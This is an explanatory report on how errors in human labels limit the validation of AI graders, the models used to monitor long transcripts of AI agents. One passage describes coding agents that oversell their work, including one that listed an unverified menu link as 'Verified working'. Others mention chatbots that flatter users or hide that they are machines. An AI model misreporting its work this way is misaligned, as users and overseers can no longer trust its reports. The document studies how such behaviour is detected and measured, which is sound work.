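# How errors in human labels limit the validation of AI graders on long transcripts

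## How a grader is checked against human labels

An AI grader is a language model that gives a verdict or score on the work of other AI systems. Developers, researchers and government testers use graders because AI systems now produce far more material than people can read. Much of this material consists of transcripts, which are full records of conversations or of AI agents' runs. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. To check whether a grader can be trusted, researchers usually have people, called annotators, label some of the same transcripts, and then count how often the grader agrees with them. This method assumes that the annotators read the transcripts correctly, which is hard to do when a transcript is hundreds of steps long.

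### What a grader reads and what it decides

A transcript of an agent at work usually opens with the task instruction, followed by the agent's comments on what it is doing, its tool calls, and the tools' output, such as file contents, search results, and error messages. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the typical length at dozens of pages in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. For one study, its staff ran agents built on nine models on 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent writes code for a user who adds requirements along the way, one of the longest sessions had 27 user messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

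A short program can answer some questions about a run without anyone reading the transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked. A program can check the database for the reservation. Graders are used for questions about what the agent did along the way. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as whether an agent failed because a tool was missing or because it refused to continue.

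*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a grader that read 8,600 real coding sessions and flagged those where the agent "oversold" its work, leaving the user with a better picture than the evidence supported. Under its rubric, or written criteria, the grader must go through the transcript several times to collect every claim the agent made to the user about what was done or checked, find the evidence for each one, decide whether that evidence contradicts the claim or is absent, and drop the claims where the agent admitted the gap. In one worked example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not get past the page's login. The rubric classifies this as overselling and as a tough call. The verdict depends on one bullet point in a summary and one server response elsewhere in the transcript, and a person checking it has to find both.

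No answer key exists for a question like that, and part of the criterion (would a reasonable user be misled?) refers to human judgement anyway, so human labels became the standard. Anthropic's engineers list "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human grading and advise teams to calibrate model graders against experts. They also list reviewer fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. Labelling is slow, too. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step of agents' runs on desktop computers. People therefore label a sample, and the grader labels the rest.

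### The validation procedure

Researchers first draw a sample. A random sample represents the material as a whole but may contain very few rare failures. Dubois and colleagues recommend over-sampling rare, important categories. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, the sample was 100 transcripts, 20 from each of five agent set-ups.

Two or more annotators then label the sample independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The three experts in MM-ToolSandBox also received exactly the information the grader had, including its instructions and the list of database changes, so that any disagreement would reflect a difference in judgement rather than evidence. The annotators' answers supply the reference labels, which researchers compare with the grader's verdicts. Some teams merge the answers into one label by vote or by averaging, while others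 compare the grader with each annotator separately.

Next the researchers measure how well the annotators agree with each other and with the grader. They accept the grader if it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states this rule outright. On all three of its scores, grader-human agreement fell within the range found between pairs of human experts, which "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". The reasoning is that if two careful people give the same label nine times in ten, one cannot expect a third reader to match either of them much more often. Errors in the labels limit the agreement that even a perfect grader could reach.

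The grader's disagreement with the annotators and the annotators' disagreement with each other need to be measured in the same way. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), three annotators scored 100 travel-planning transcripts from 1 to 5. The grader's scores differed from theirs by 0.52 points on average, and the annotators differed from their own median by 0.48. But the median of three scores is always one annotator's own score, so at least one of the three distances is always zero. This lowers the annotators' average, so the comparison probably understates how well the grader did relative to them.

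### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand and also easy to inflate, because two people who label carelessly will still coincide often when one label is much commoner than the other. Kappa (in full, Cohen's kappa) corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, and divides the remainder by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

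kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each pass 90 of 100 transcripts and agree on 84. If each had passed 90% of transcripts at random, both would pass a given transcript with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Kappa is low because the annotators agreed on only two more transcripts than expected by chance.

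| | Annotator B passes | Annotator B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A passes | 82 | 8 |
| Annotator A fails | 8 | 2 |

Each annotator failed ten transcripts, but only two transcripts were the same. The annotators therefore hardly agree about which runs went wrong, which is what a reader of the results most wants to know. If each had passed half the transcripts instead of nine in ten, the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68.

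A grader that passes every transcript without reading it would agree with each annotator on 90 transcripts, more than the 84 on which the annotators agree with each other, so it would meet the acceptance rule on raw agreement. Its kappa with either annotator would be exactly 0. Real graders are not that bad, but raw agreement also overstates how well they match human labels. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 graders and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every one.

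Neither number separates false passes, where the grader passes an item that should fail, from false fails, where it fails an item that should pass. The always-pass grader commits ten false passes by either annotator's labels and no false fails. Which error matters more depends on the use. Someone screening transcripts for misconduct can tolerate extra false fails more easily than false passes. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports that one grader wrongly passed 188 rubric criteria, measured against human labels, and another wrongly passed 79. The more lenient grader's average score was 0.83, where people gave 0.70. In such counts, an item "should fail" if a person failed it, so a wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error.

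### The acceptance rule at work

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for chatbot replies that flatter users, foster dependence or hide that the speaker is a machine. Huang and colleagues checked their grader, Claude Opus 4.6, against six annotators, who judged whether each of 90 replies violated a stated requirement. Two annotators labeled each reply, and they agreed on 88.9% of replies (kappa 0.76). The grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). Huang and colleagues concluded that the grader was roughly as consistent with people as people were with each other. With 90 replies, the sampling error is about six points either way, so the 2.2-point gap is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one.

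Their second, more informative study covered 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine requirements. The pooled agreement rates were again close, at 86.7% between people and 82.2% between the grader and people. On flattery, however, the annotators agreed with each other on 90% of replies, while the grader matched them on only 70%. On emotional expression, the grader agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other, 92.5% against 85%. Twenty replies per requirement is a small sample, but the spread is wide enough to show how pooling can hide a criterion that the grader handles badly. Some of the agreement may also come from the fact that the annotators belonged to the research group, which had revised its rubrics until this grader's verdicts matched its own reading of each requirement. The items were single replies, short enough to read in full, so applying the result to long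 transcripts would require further evidence.

The labels in the other case are much weaker. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether models abandon a position under "epistemic attack", in which a user argues, for example, that no claim can be known or that the model has no lasting self to hold commitments. Their grader, GPT-4o, compared each reply with the same model's answer to a neutral question and marked the position as held, partly given up or fully given up. One annotator labelled 152 items and a second labelled 30 of them. When partly and fully given up were treated as one category, the two annotators agreed on 70% of those 30 items, a kappa of 0.395. The grader's kappas with human labels on the same items ranged from 0.405 to 0.469.

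This grader does well by the acceptance rule because it agrees with people slightly more than they agree with each other. Au and Noronha attribute the low figures to ambiguity near the boundary between holding and partly giving way, rather than to a systematic failure of the grader, because the grader and the annotator chose opposite ends of the scale on only 2.6% of the 152 items.

That reading is reasonable, but the numbers also fit others. With only thirty items, a rough 95% interval around the kappa of 0.395 runs from below 0.1 to above 0.7. In the full table of verdicts, if a held position counts as a pass, the grader failed 22 of the 59 replies that the annotator passed and passed 12 of the 93 that the annotator failed. With 34 disagreements in all, this lean towards failing replies could be chance, but a slightly too strict grader would produce the same pattern, and comparing kappas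 would not reveal it. More generally, the comparison sets a lower bar for the grader when the annotators agree less with each other.

One way to test whether ambiguity explains a grader's disagreement with human labels is to look only at items on which the annotators agreed. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* for a grader that labelled how models respond when users push back. Its hardest task was to say whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between grader and annotator and 0.54 between annotators, and Alnasser and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to how fine the distinctions are. But where both annotators chose the same label, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% on the other aspects they coded. Merging the four labels into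 "kept" and "dropped" raised the figure to 85.2%. The difficulty does lie in the fine distinctions, as they say, but the grader often got these wrong even when two people agreed, which the nearly equal kappas did not show.

Comparison with human labels can also reveal a grader's weaknesses on long transcripts. Wang and colleagues had a reviewer label each computer-use run before seeing the first annotator's work, and the two agreed with kappas between 0.85 and 0.99. They then scored the graders with macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The strongest grader came close to the human score at identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at (97.0 against 98.4) but fell far short at judging whether that subgoal was feasible (61.9 against 91.6). The shortfall is clear because the human labels were so consistent. Producing those labels for 305 tasks took 25 trained annotators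 and reviewers more than 5,000 person-hours.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it was meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. A grader that looks only at an agent's closing summary may return the same verdict on every rerun, but that verdict will be wrong whenever the summary is false.

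Agreement between annotators working independently is evidence that their labels are reliable, meaning repeatable, but they may all have missed the same step. Researchers who treat grader-human agreement as evidence of validity rely on what measurement theorists call convergent validity, in which a new measure is trusted because it agrees with an older one already shown to be valid. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that work on graders has mostly skipped establishing that human evaluation is valid. They point out that human evaluation of generated text has a long record of vague instructions and shifting definitions, so it may not be valid either.

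*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared three graders with the average score of three annotators. The graders were consistent with one another, but each correlated only weakly with that average (0.16 to 0.33), and the paper warns against using graders as a drop-in substitute for people. However, the annotators barely agreed among themselves on how comprehensive the legal reasoning was, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.09, so even a grader with flawless legal judgement might correlate weakly with their average.

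High agreement with human labels doesn't necessarily show that a grader is right, because the labels themselves may be wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring methods blind to the property the labels were supposed to record still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. Guessing would account for some of those matches, but an annotator and a grader can also agree without either having examined the property. On a thousand-step transcript, both have good reason to take the same shortcut, such as trusting the agent's final message.

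## How label errors limit what agreement can show

The effect of label errors on a validation depends on how many labels are wrong and how often the grader gives the same wrong verdicts. Let a be the grader's true accuracy (the share of transcripts it judges correctly), e the error rate of the reference labels, and A the measured agreement between the grader and those labels. A validation study measures A, but its readers want to know a. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that many benchmarks treat the two as the same number. The calculations below assume that every transcript has one correct verdict, even if nobody knows it.

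### The ceiling and the bound

A grader that judges every transcript correctly disagrees with the labels exactly where the labels are wrong. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, its measured agreement is 1 − e, which is the ceiling. For example, if one label in five is wrong, a flawless grader agrees with 80% of the labels.

The same reasoning limits how far A can stray from a for any grader. On a transcript with a correct label, the grader agrees with the label exactly when the grader is right, so agreement and accuracy count the same transcripts. They can differ only on the transcripts with wrong labels, which make up a share e of the total. Hence

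A − e ≤ a ≤ A + e

The proof doesn't assume anything about why the errors happened or whether the grader and annotators tend to err together. But the range it gives for the grader's true accuracy is wide when many labels are wrong. If agreement (A) is 0.80 and the label error rate (e) is 0.20, true accuracy can be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00.

For pass-or-fail verdicts it is possible to say what decides where in that range the grader falls. Let s be the share of wrong labels that the grader repeats. Each repeated mistake counts as an agreement although the grader is wrong, and each contradicted mistake counts as a disagreement although the grader is right. Correcting for both gives

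a = A + e(1 − 2s)

The table shows this for 100 transcripts, 80 with correct labels and 20 with wrong ones. In every row, the grader agrees with 80 of the 100 labels.

| Wrong labels repeated (of 20) | Correct labels matched (of 80) | Grader's correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 15 | 65 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |

As the table shows, measured agreement is a cautious estimate of accuracy only if the grader repeats no more than half of the wrong labels. People often read it as cautious because some disagreements must be the annotators' fault. Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of labels. Agreement is a lower bound on accuracy if, on the items the reference gets wrong, the grader is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. That condition fails if the grader and annotators tend to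 overlook the same steps.

A grader can score above the ceiling, but only by repeating wrong labels. For example, a grader that copied all 100 labels would score 100% and be right 80% of the time.

Medical researchers often face this problem when they judge a new test against an older, fallible one. They call the result misclassification bias, or imperfect gold standard bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it can make the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from user feedback or third-party adjudication contained more errors than the best spam filters made, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

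### What the assumption of independent errors adds

To get a single estimate of a instead of a range, one has to assume something about how the errors fall. The usual assumption is that they are independent, so that the grader is no likelier to err on a transcript the annotators got wrong than on any other. With two possible labels, grader and reference agree either when both are right or when both are wrong, since two wrong answers must then be the same answer. Multiplying the probabilities gives

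A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and solving for a gives

a = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

provided that e is below one half. A grader that is 90% accurate, checked against labels that are 90% accurate, will show an agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. With A = 0.80 and e = 0.20, the formula gives a = 1.00. Independence has turned a range of 40 points into one number, and the number happens to be the most flattering in the range.

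The errors should also be symmetric, meaning equally common on transcripts that deserve a pass and on those that deserve a fail. Suppose annotators and grader both miss violations far more often than they raise false alarms. Their errors will then pile up on the transcripts with violations, even if neither is influenced by anything the other finds hard. (If one of the two has symmetric errors, the formula still holds.)

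Even when the assumptions hold, the correction increases sampling error, because dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies chance fluctuations in A. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derived how many noisy test labels provide as much information as one perfect label, assuming independence and a known labelling error rate. They called the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. If a grader is 90% accurate and the human labels have a 20% error rate, a comparison of sampling variances shows that about six noisy labels provide as much information as one correct label. A hundred noisy labels would establish the grader's accuracy only to within about 14 points either way.

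Lam and Stork took the error rate as known. In medicine, it can come from an earlier validation of the reference test, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* names three algebraic corrections that use such figures. All three require errors to be independent among patients with the disease and among those without it. Another approach estimates each labeller's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several labellers, without any correct labels. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reviews this work and finds that most of the models also assume independence. It also reports a comparison by Holodnak and colleagues in which estimates that relied on independence became less reliable as the labellers' errors became more dependent. The correction is therefore weakest when graders and annotators make the same mistakes, and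 this cannot be determined from A alone.

The formula's assumptions can be partly checked. If A exceeds 1 − e, the formula gives an accuracy above 100%, so either the assumptions are false or the result is due to chance. In the chatbot study by Huang and colleagues, the annotators' 85% agreement on emotional expression implies a ceiling of about 92% under the independence model, just below the grader's 92.5%. With only 20 replies, chance easily explains the excess. In a large sample, the same excess would be evidence of shared mistakes.

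### Why agreement between people is not the ceiling

Two annotators who each err at rate e, independently, agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement, H, is

H = (1 − e)² + e²

which is lower than the ceiling. The difference, (1 − e) − H, works out at e(1 − 2e), a positive number for any error rate between zero and one half. When two people are compared, either may have slipped. When a perfect grader is compared with a person, only the person can have.

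The formula for H is the formula for A with the grader's accuracy set at 1 − e. On these assumptions, if a grader agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other, it is exactly as accurate as one annotator. The acceptance rule in the previous section tests only whether a grader reaches that accuracy.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work tasks, supply figures to try this on. Their experts agreed with each other 71% of the time about which of two pieces of work was better, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Solving the formula for H gives the experts' error rate:

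e = (1 − √(2H − 1)) / 2 = (1 − √0.42) / 2 ≈ 0.18

The ceiling is then about 82%, and the grader's accuracy is (0.66 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 75%. The grader's agreement with the experts is 16 points below the ceiling, although the paper describes it as only 5% below the experts' agreement with one another. On these estimates, the grader picks the wrong piece of work in 25% of comparisons, compared with 18% for an expert.

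This calculation assumes that each comparison has a right answer, that all experts are equally accurate, that all comparisons are equally hard, that each expert's errors are independent of the other experts' errors and the grader's, and that there are only two possible verdicts. The last assumption is false here because experts could also declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues scored verdicts as 0, 0.5 or 1 and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a win have an agreement of 0.5.

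Pairs in which only one party declares a tie earn half credit, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, so they distort the agreement figures little. The distortion comes from pairs in which both parties declare a tie, which earn full credit where two coin flips would earn half on average. Suppose both parties tie in 4% of pairs, as they would if each called one comparison in five a tie at random. Removing the excess credit then lowers both agreement figures by two points. Starting from the paper's more exact figures of 70.8% and 65.7%, the ceiling becomes about 81% and the grader's accuracy about 72%. The estimate of 75% is therefore accurate to within a few points at best, even if the independence assumption holds.

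Doubt about independence matters more. If experts share mistakes, for instance because some comparisons mislead nearly everyone, they agree more than their accuracy warrants. The observed 71% would then hide a higher error rate. It can put only a lower limit on that rate. Each disagreement contains at least one error, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, or 14.5%. Xu and colleagues get a tighter limit by assuming that one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. Annotators of equal accuracy then have an accuracy of at most √H, here 84%. (For annotators of unequal accuracy, the version they prove counts each person's perfect agreement with himself or herself in the average, which loosens the limit when there are few annotators.)

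They use this limit to certify systems as better than people. They treat a system's agreement with the merged human labels as a lower bound on its accuracy. The system passes if that agreement exceeds the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy by more than sampling error could explain. Under their assumptions, several existing models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another passed. The GDPval grader would fail by a wide margin, because its agreement is 66% and the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy is 84%.

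Many researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between people as the most a machine could achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same belief in journals, university lectures and textbook slides, and tested it with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled items by the same noisy rule, which made a positive label more likely for items with higher scores. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of these labels, then compared all three on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58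 for the annotators against each other.

The simulated model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it always chose the likelier label, while each annotator sometimes chose the other one. This could still happen when the two annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, but not when the model lacked information that strongly influenced their decisions. Richie and colleagues cite earlier work by Boguslav and Cohen, who found the same result for 20 real systems in six papers.

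A high score of this kind doesn't show that a system is right. The simulated annotators made random errors, which average out in training. If both had been consistently wrong about one type of item, the model would have learned that error too.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score short answers against a given correct answer. They compared the models' kappas with the average kappa between pairs of human experts, which was 0.801. They called the 23 models within one standard deviation of that average "human-like". Four more models scored higher, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813. Han and colleagues called these "super-consistent" and thought the higher scores could reflect either better reliability or oversimplified judgement. If labels were balanced between pass and fail and errors were independent, a perfect grader would reach a kappa of √0.801,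 or about 0.89. The experts used a three-point scale, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the four models were about as accurate as one expert. It also means that a perfect grader would probably score too high to count as human-like.

### When violations are rare

It is unrealistic to assume symmetric errors when people look for rare misconduct in long transcripts, because missing a violation is much easier than inventing one. Suppose 5% of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation, and annotators miss half of the violations and wrongly flag 2% of the other transcripts. A perfect grader would compare with their labels as follows.

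| | Annotators flag | Annotators pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (grader flags) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| No violation (grader passes) | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

The grader in this example has made no mistakes, but label errors make its precision and recall look poor. Its agreement with the labels still looks excellent, at 956 in 1,000, or 95.6%. Precision, the share of the grader's flags that the labels confirm, is 25 of 50, or 50%. Recall, the share of labelled violations that the grader flags, is 25 of 44, or 57%. The 25 apparent false fails are violations that the annotators missed, and the 19 apparent false passes are transcripts with no violation that the annotators labelled as violations.

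The always-pass grader from the previous section would also agree with 956 labels here, tying with the perfect grader on raw agreement. It would score higher than the perfect grader if the annotators had missed more than half of the violations. A third grader that flagged only the 25 obvious violations the annotators also caught would reach 98.1% agreement with perfect precision. It would beat the perfect grader on every measure mentioned here except recall, where they would tie. Choosing a grader by these measures would therefore mean choosing one that misses half of the violations.

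The annotators' agreement with each other gives some warning if it is corrected for chance. If their errors are independent within each type of transcript, two annotators agree on 93.8% of transcripts, but their kappa is only 0.26. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends analysing the pattern of disagreements as well as reporting a coefficient. In this example, rechecking the 44 disputed transcripts would show that the grader was right about all of them.

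Over-sampling rare failures, as Dubois and colleagues advise, gives researchers more violations to look at but also changes the measured scores. If violations made up 20% of the sample and the annotators were as careful as before, the perfect grader's measured recall would rise from 57% to 86%, because false alarms would make up a smaller share of what the annotators flagged. Recall is supposed to be independent of how common violations are. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows by simulation that recall and several other popular measures lose this independence when the reference labels contain errors. In one case, a classifier no better than a coin toss got a high score on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which its advocates recommend because it supposedly rewards only classifiers that do well on both classes.

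If the annotators' own rates of error are available, a correction is possible here too. Sherwin (2022) gives formulas for medical tests in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. They use the reference's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches (here 0.50), and its specificity, the share of non-cases it clears (0.98). With N transcripts in all, the true number of violations is

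(N × specificity − number passed) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (980 − 956) / 0.48 = 50, the right answer. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If researchers believed it to be 0.97, they would estimate 30 violations, and at 0.99 they would estimate 69. To tell these apart they would have to know the annotators' false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes a great many innocent transcripts with labels known to be correct.

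### Choosing between graders

Labels too poor to measure a grader's accuracy may still show which of two graders is better. Under the independence formula, A rises whenever a rises, so the more accurate grader has the higher expected agreement. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues this for image classifiers and concludes that a small validation set with noisy labels is reliable for selecting a model.

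Ranking graders by agreement with human labels fails if one grader shares the annotators' errors and the other does not. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a grader that is 90% accurate with independent errors agrees with the labels 74% of the time. A grader that is only 80% accurate but repeats three-quarters of the wrong labels agrees 90% of the time. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulated medical tests. The bias in the estimated difference between two tests was fairly small in realistic settings, and became strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference test's and the other's were not. Comparing two prompts for the same model is therefore probably safer than comparing a model trained to imitate annotators with one that wasn't.

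### Numerical scores

When graders and annotators give scores instead of verdicts, researchers usually report a correlation. Random error lowers correlations in a way that Charles Spearman described in 1904:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grader × reliability of annotators)

The true correlation is the correlation between the two sets of scores with their random errors removed. These errors tend to weaken the observed correlation, an effect Spearman called attenuation. Reliability here is a number between 0 and 1, and correlating two independent sets of scores of the same kind gives an estimate of it.

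For one collection of summaries scored by experts, the average correlation between two experts was 0.74, according to Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. A grader with no errors at all would then be expected to correlate at √0.74, or 0.86, with a single expert. If an actual grader correlated at 0.60 with that expert and gave the same scores on every run, its estimated true correlation would be 0.60 / 0.86, or 0.70. For a collection of prompts rated for quality, where annotators correlated at only 0.41, the most an error-free grader could expect is 0.64. It would fail the cut-off of 0.80 that Han and colleagues set for their graders, if one applied it to single annotators. (They used the average of three, which is more reliable.)

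Spearman's formula corrects only for random error. If all the experts gave higher scores to longer summaries, the habit would raise their correlation with each other and so count as reliability. A grader with the same habit would look more accurate, and dividing by 0.86 would raise its apparent accuracy further.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a statistical test to replace the informal comparison of agreement rates. It evaluates whether a grader represents a group of annotators better than a member of the group does. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

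1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label the grader matches, and the share whose label the excluded annotator matches.
2. Count the items on which the grader does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the items on which the annotator does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the grader's share of such items exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a machine. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
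4. Repeat this for every annotator, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of annotators whom the grader beats in this sense. At 0.5 or more, the grader passes.

When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, ε, for four models on ten collections of labels, nearly every model failed on nearly every collection with ε below 0.05 and passed on nearly every collection with ε above 0.3. At 0.2, a grader can win against an expert despite doing up to 20 points worse, if the sample is large enough.

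The procedure improves on comparing two averages because it accounts for sampling error, gives a definite answer and uses each annotator's labels separately. But it still judges the grader against the annotators' collective opinion. Suppose two annotators pass a transcript and a third, who read further, finds a violation and fails it. A grader that wrongly passes the transcript beats the third annotator and ties with the other two, while a grader that correctly fails it only ties with all three. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible grader by their measure always gives the majority's label, which means it would also reproduce every mistake the majority made.

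Skewed labels can also let a poor grader pass the test. In the collection of summaries, human experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Of six models prompted without examples, only Mistral-7B passed on that criterion. It is a small model whose scores across the whole collection barely correlated with the experts' (0.12), and it passed because it, too, gave the top score to nearly everything. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer labels more weight in such cases.

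Calderon and colleagues also warn that somebody could make a grader pass by comparing it with weak annotators. In their simulations, a grader of fixed quality passed more easily as the annotators' labels became more random. Noisy labels also make differences harder to detect, which offers some protection in small samples, but with enough items a mediocre grader can beat poor annotators. They therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use a smaller allowance and more items if agreement was low.

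That remedy works for annotators who are visibly inconsistent. The simulations drew each annotator's errors independently, so worse annotators always agreed less. Annotators who all missed the same step would agree well and still set a low standard for the AI grader.

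## How people misread long material: skimming, fatigue and missed steps

The error rate e in the previous section combines all sources of human labeling error. On a long transcript, an annotator may have too little time for each step, may grow less careful as the session goes on, or may miss the one detail that decides the verdict even when rested and unhurried. Length makes all three more likely, so a higher error rate on longer transcripts isn't enough to identify the cause.

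Experiments could separate the effects of time pressure, decline over a session, and overlooked details. Researchers could test for time pressure by giving randomly chosen annotators more time on the same transcripts and seeing whether errors fall. Comparing annotators who happened to work fast or slowly is weaker evidence, because people tend to slow down on hard items. Researchers could test for decline by showing the same transcript to some annotators early in a session and to others late. They could test for overlooked details by planting an error, giving fresh readers unlimited time, and counting how many find it. Of the studies described below, only those with planted or known errors come close to any of these designs.

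### How small errors add up

Suppose a transcript should fail if any of its steps is faulty, and a careful reader wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others. The reader passes a clean transcript of n steps only by flagging none of them, which has probability

(1 − f)^n

If the chance f of wrongly flagging a correct step is 1%, the reader passes a clean 10-step transcript 90% of the time and a clean 50-step one 61% of the time. The table also includes transcripts with one faulty step, assuming the reader notices the fault 70% of the time.

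| Steps | Clean transcripts passed | Transcripts with one faulty step passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 27% |
| 50 | 61% | 18% |
| 200 | 13% | 4% |

The right-hand column improves with length because more labels are right by accident. On 50 steps, the reader fails 82% of the faulty transcripts but notices the fault in only 70%. The reader fails the other 12% over a step that was fine. Nobody can identify these accidental labels unless annotators record which step they objected to.

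Checking each flagged step a second time reduces the number of clean transcripts that the reader wrongly fails. If the second check clears four in five mistaken flags, f falls to 0.2% and the reader passes 90% of clean 50-step transcripts. But it doesn't catch faults that the reader never flagged.

Skimming also reduces mistaken flags. A reader who checks only 10 of the 50 steps, picked at random, passes 90% of clean transcripts and 78% of those with one fault. If 5% of all transcripts are faulty, this reader labels 87% of them correctly, compared with 62% for someone who reads every step. With second looks, the skimmer labels 94% correctly and the full reader 90%. Labels from skimming can therefore be more accurate overall while missing most of the failures researchers wanted to find.

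### Length and time per item

Research on machine translation offers some data on how reading time changes with length. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz et al., 2021) compares two annual evaluations in which bilingual annotators scored translated news articles from 0 to 100, first segment by segment (a segment is roughly a sentence) and then as a whole. In 2019, annotators saw one segment at a time and could not go back. The full document appeared only after they had scored every segment. In 2020, the whole document stayed on one scrollable screen, with each source sentence beside its translation. Each evaluation collected about 13,000 document scores.

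In the 2019 set-up, the time annotators took over the document score stopped rising beyond about 20 segments, but in the 2020 set-up it kept rising. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a wall of text overloaded the 2019 annotators, who then fell back on "safe" scores. Those annotators took 12 seconds on average to give a document score, which is long enough to glance over an article but not to reread it. The 2020 annotators took only 6 seconds, but they had already spent much longer on the segments with the rest of the article in view. A document of more than 20 segments took them 12 minutes in total, compared with 7 minutes in 2019.

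This extra effort did not always bring higher agreement between annotators. Overall, agreement on the document score was somewhat higher in 2020 than in 2019, but in 2020 it fell as documents got longer. In 2019 it levelled off for the longest documents and ended up higher than in 2020. If the explanation about safe scores is right, the annotators who read the longest documents less carefully agreed more on them because they gave similar, cautious scores in the middle of the range. A researcher who saw only the agreement figures for these documents would have preferred the worse labels.

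The comparison can't establish that explanation, because the two years used different articles and translation systems, nobody knew the correct scores, and Grundkiewicz and colleagues did the analysis after the event. Timing data are also hard to interpret. In 2020, annotators spent 86 seconds on the first three segments of a document and 51 on the last three. Their attention may have flagged, but Grundkiewicz and colleagues think it more likely that the annotators had read ahead and needed less time by the end.

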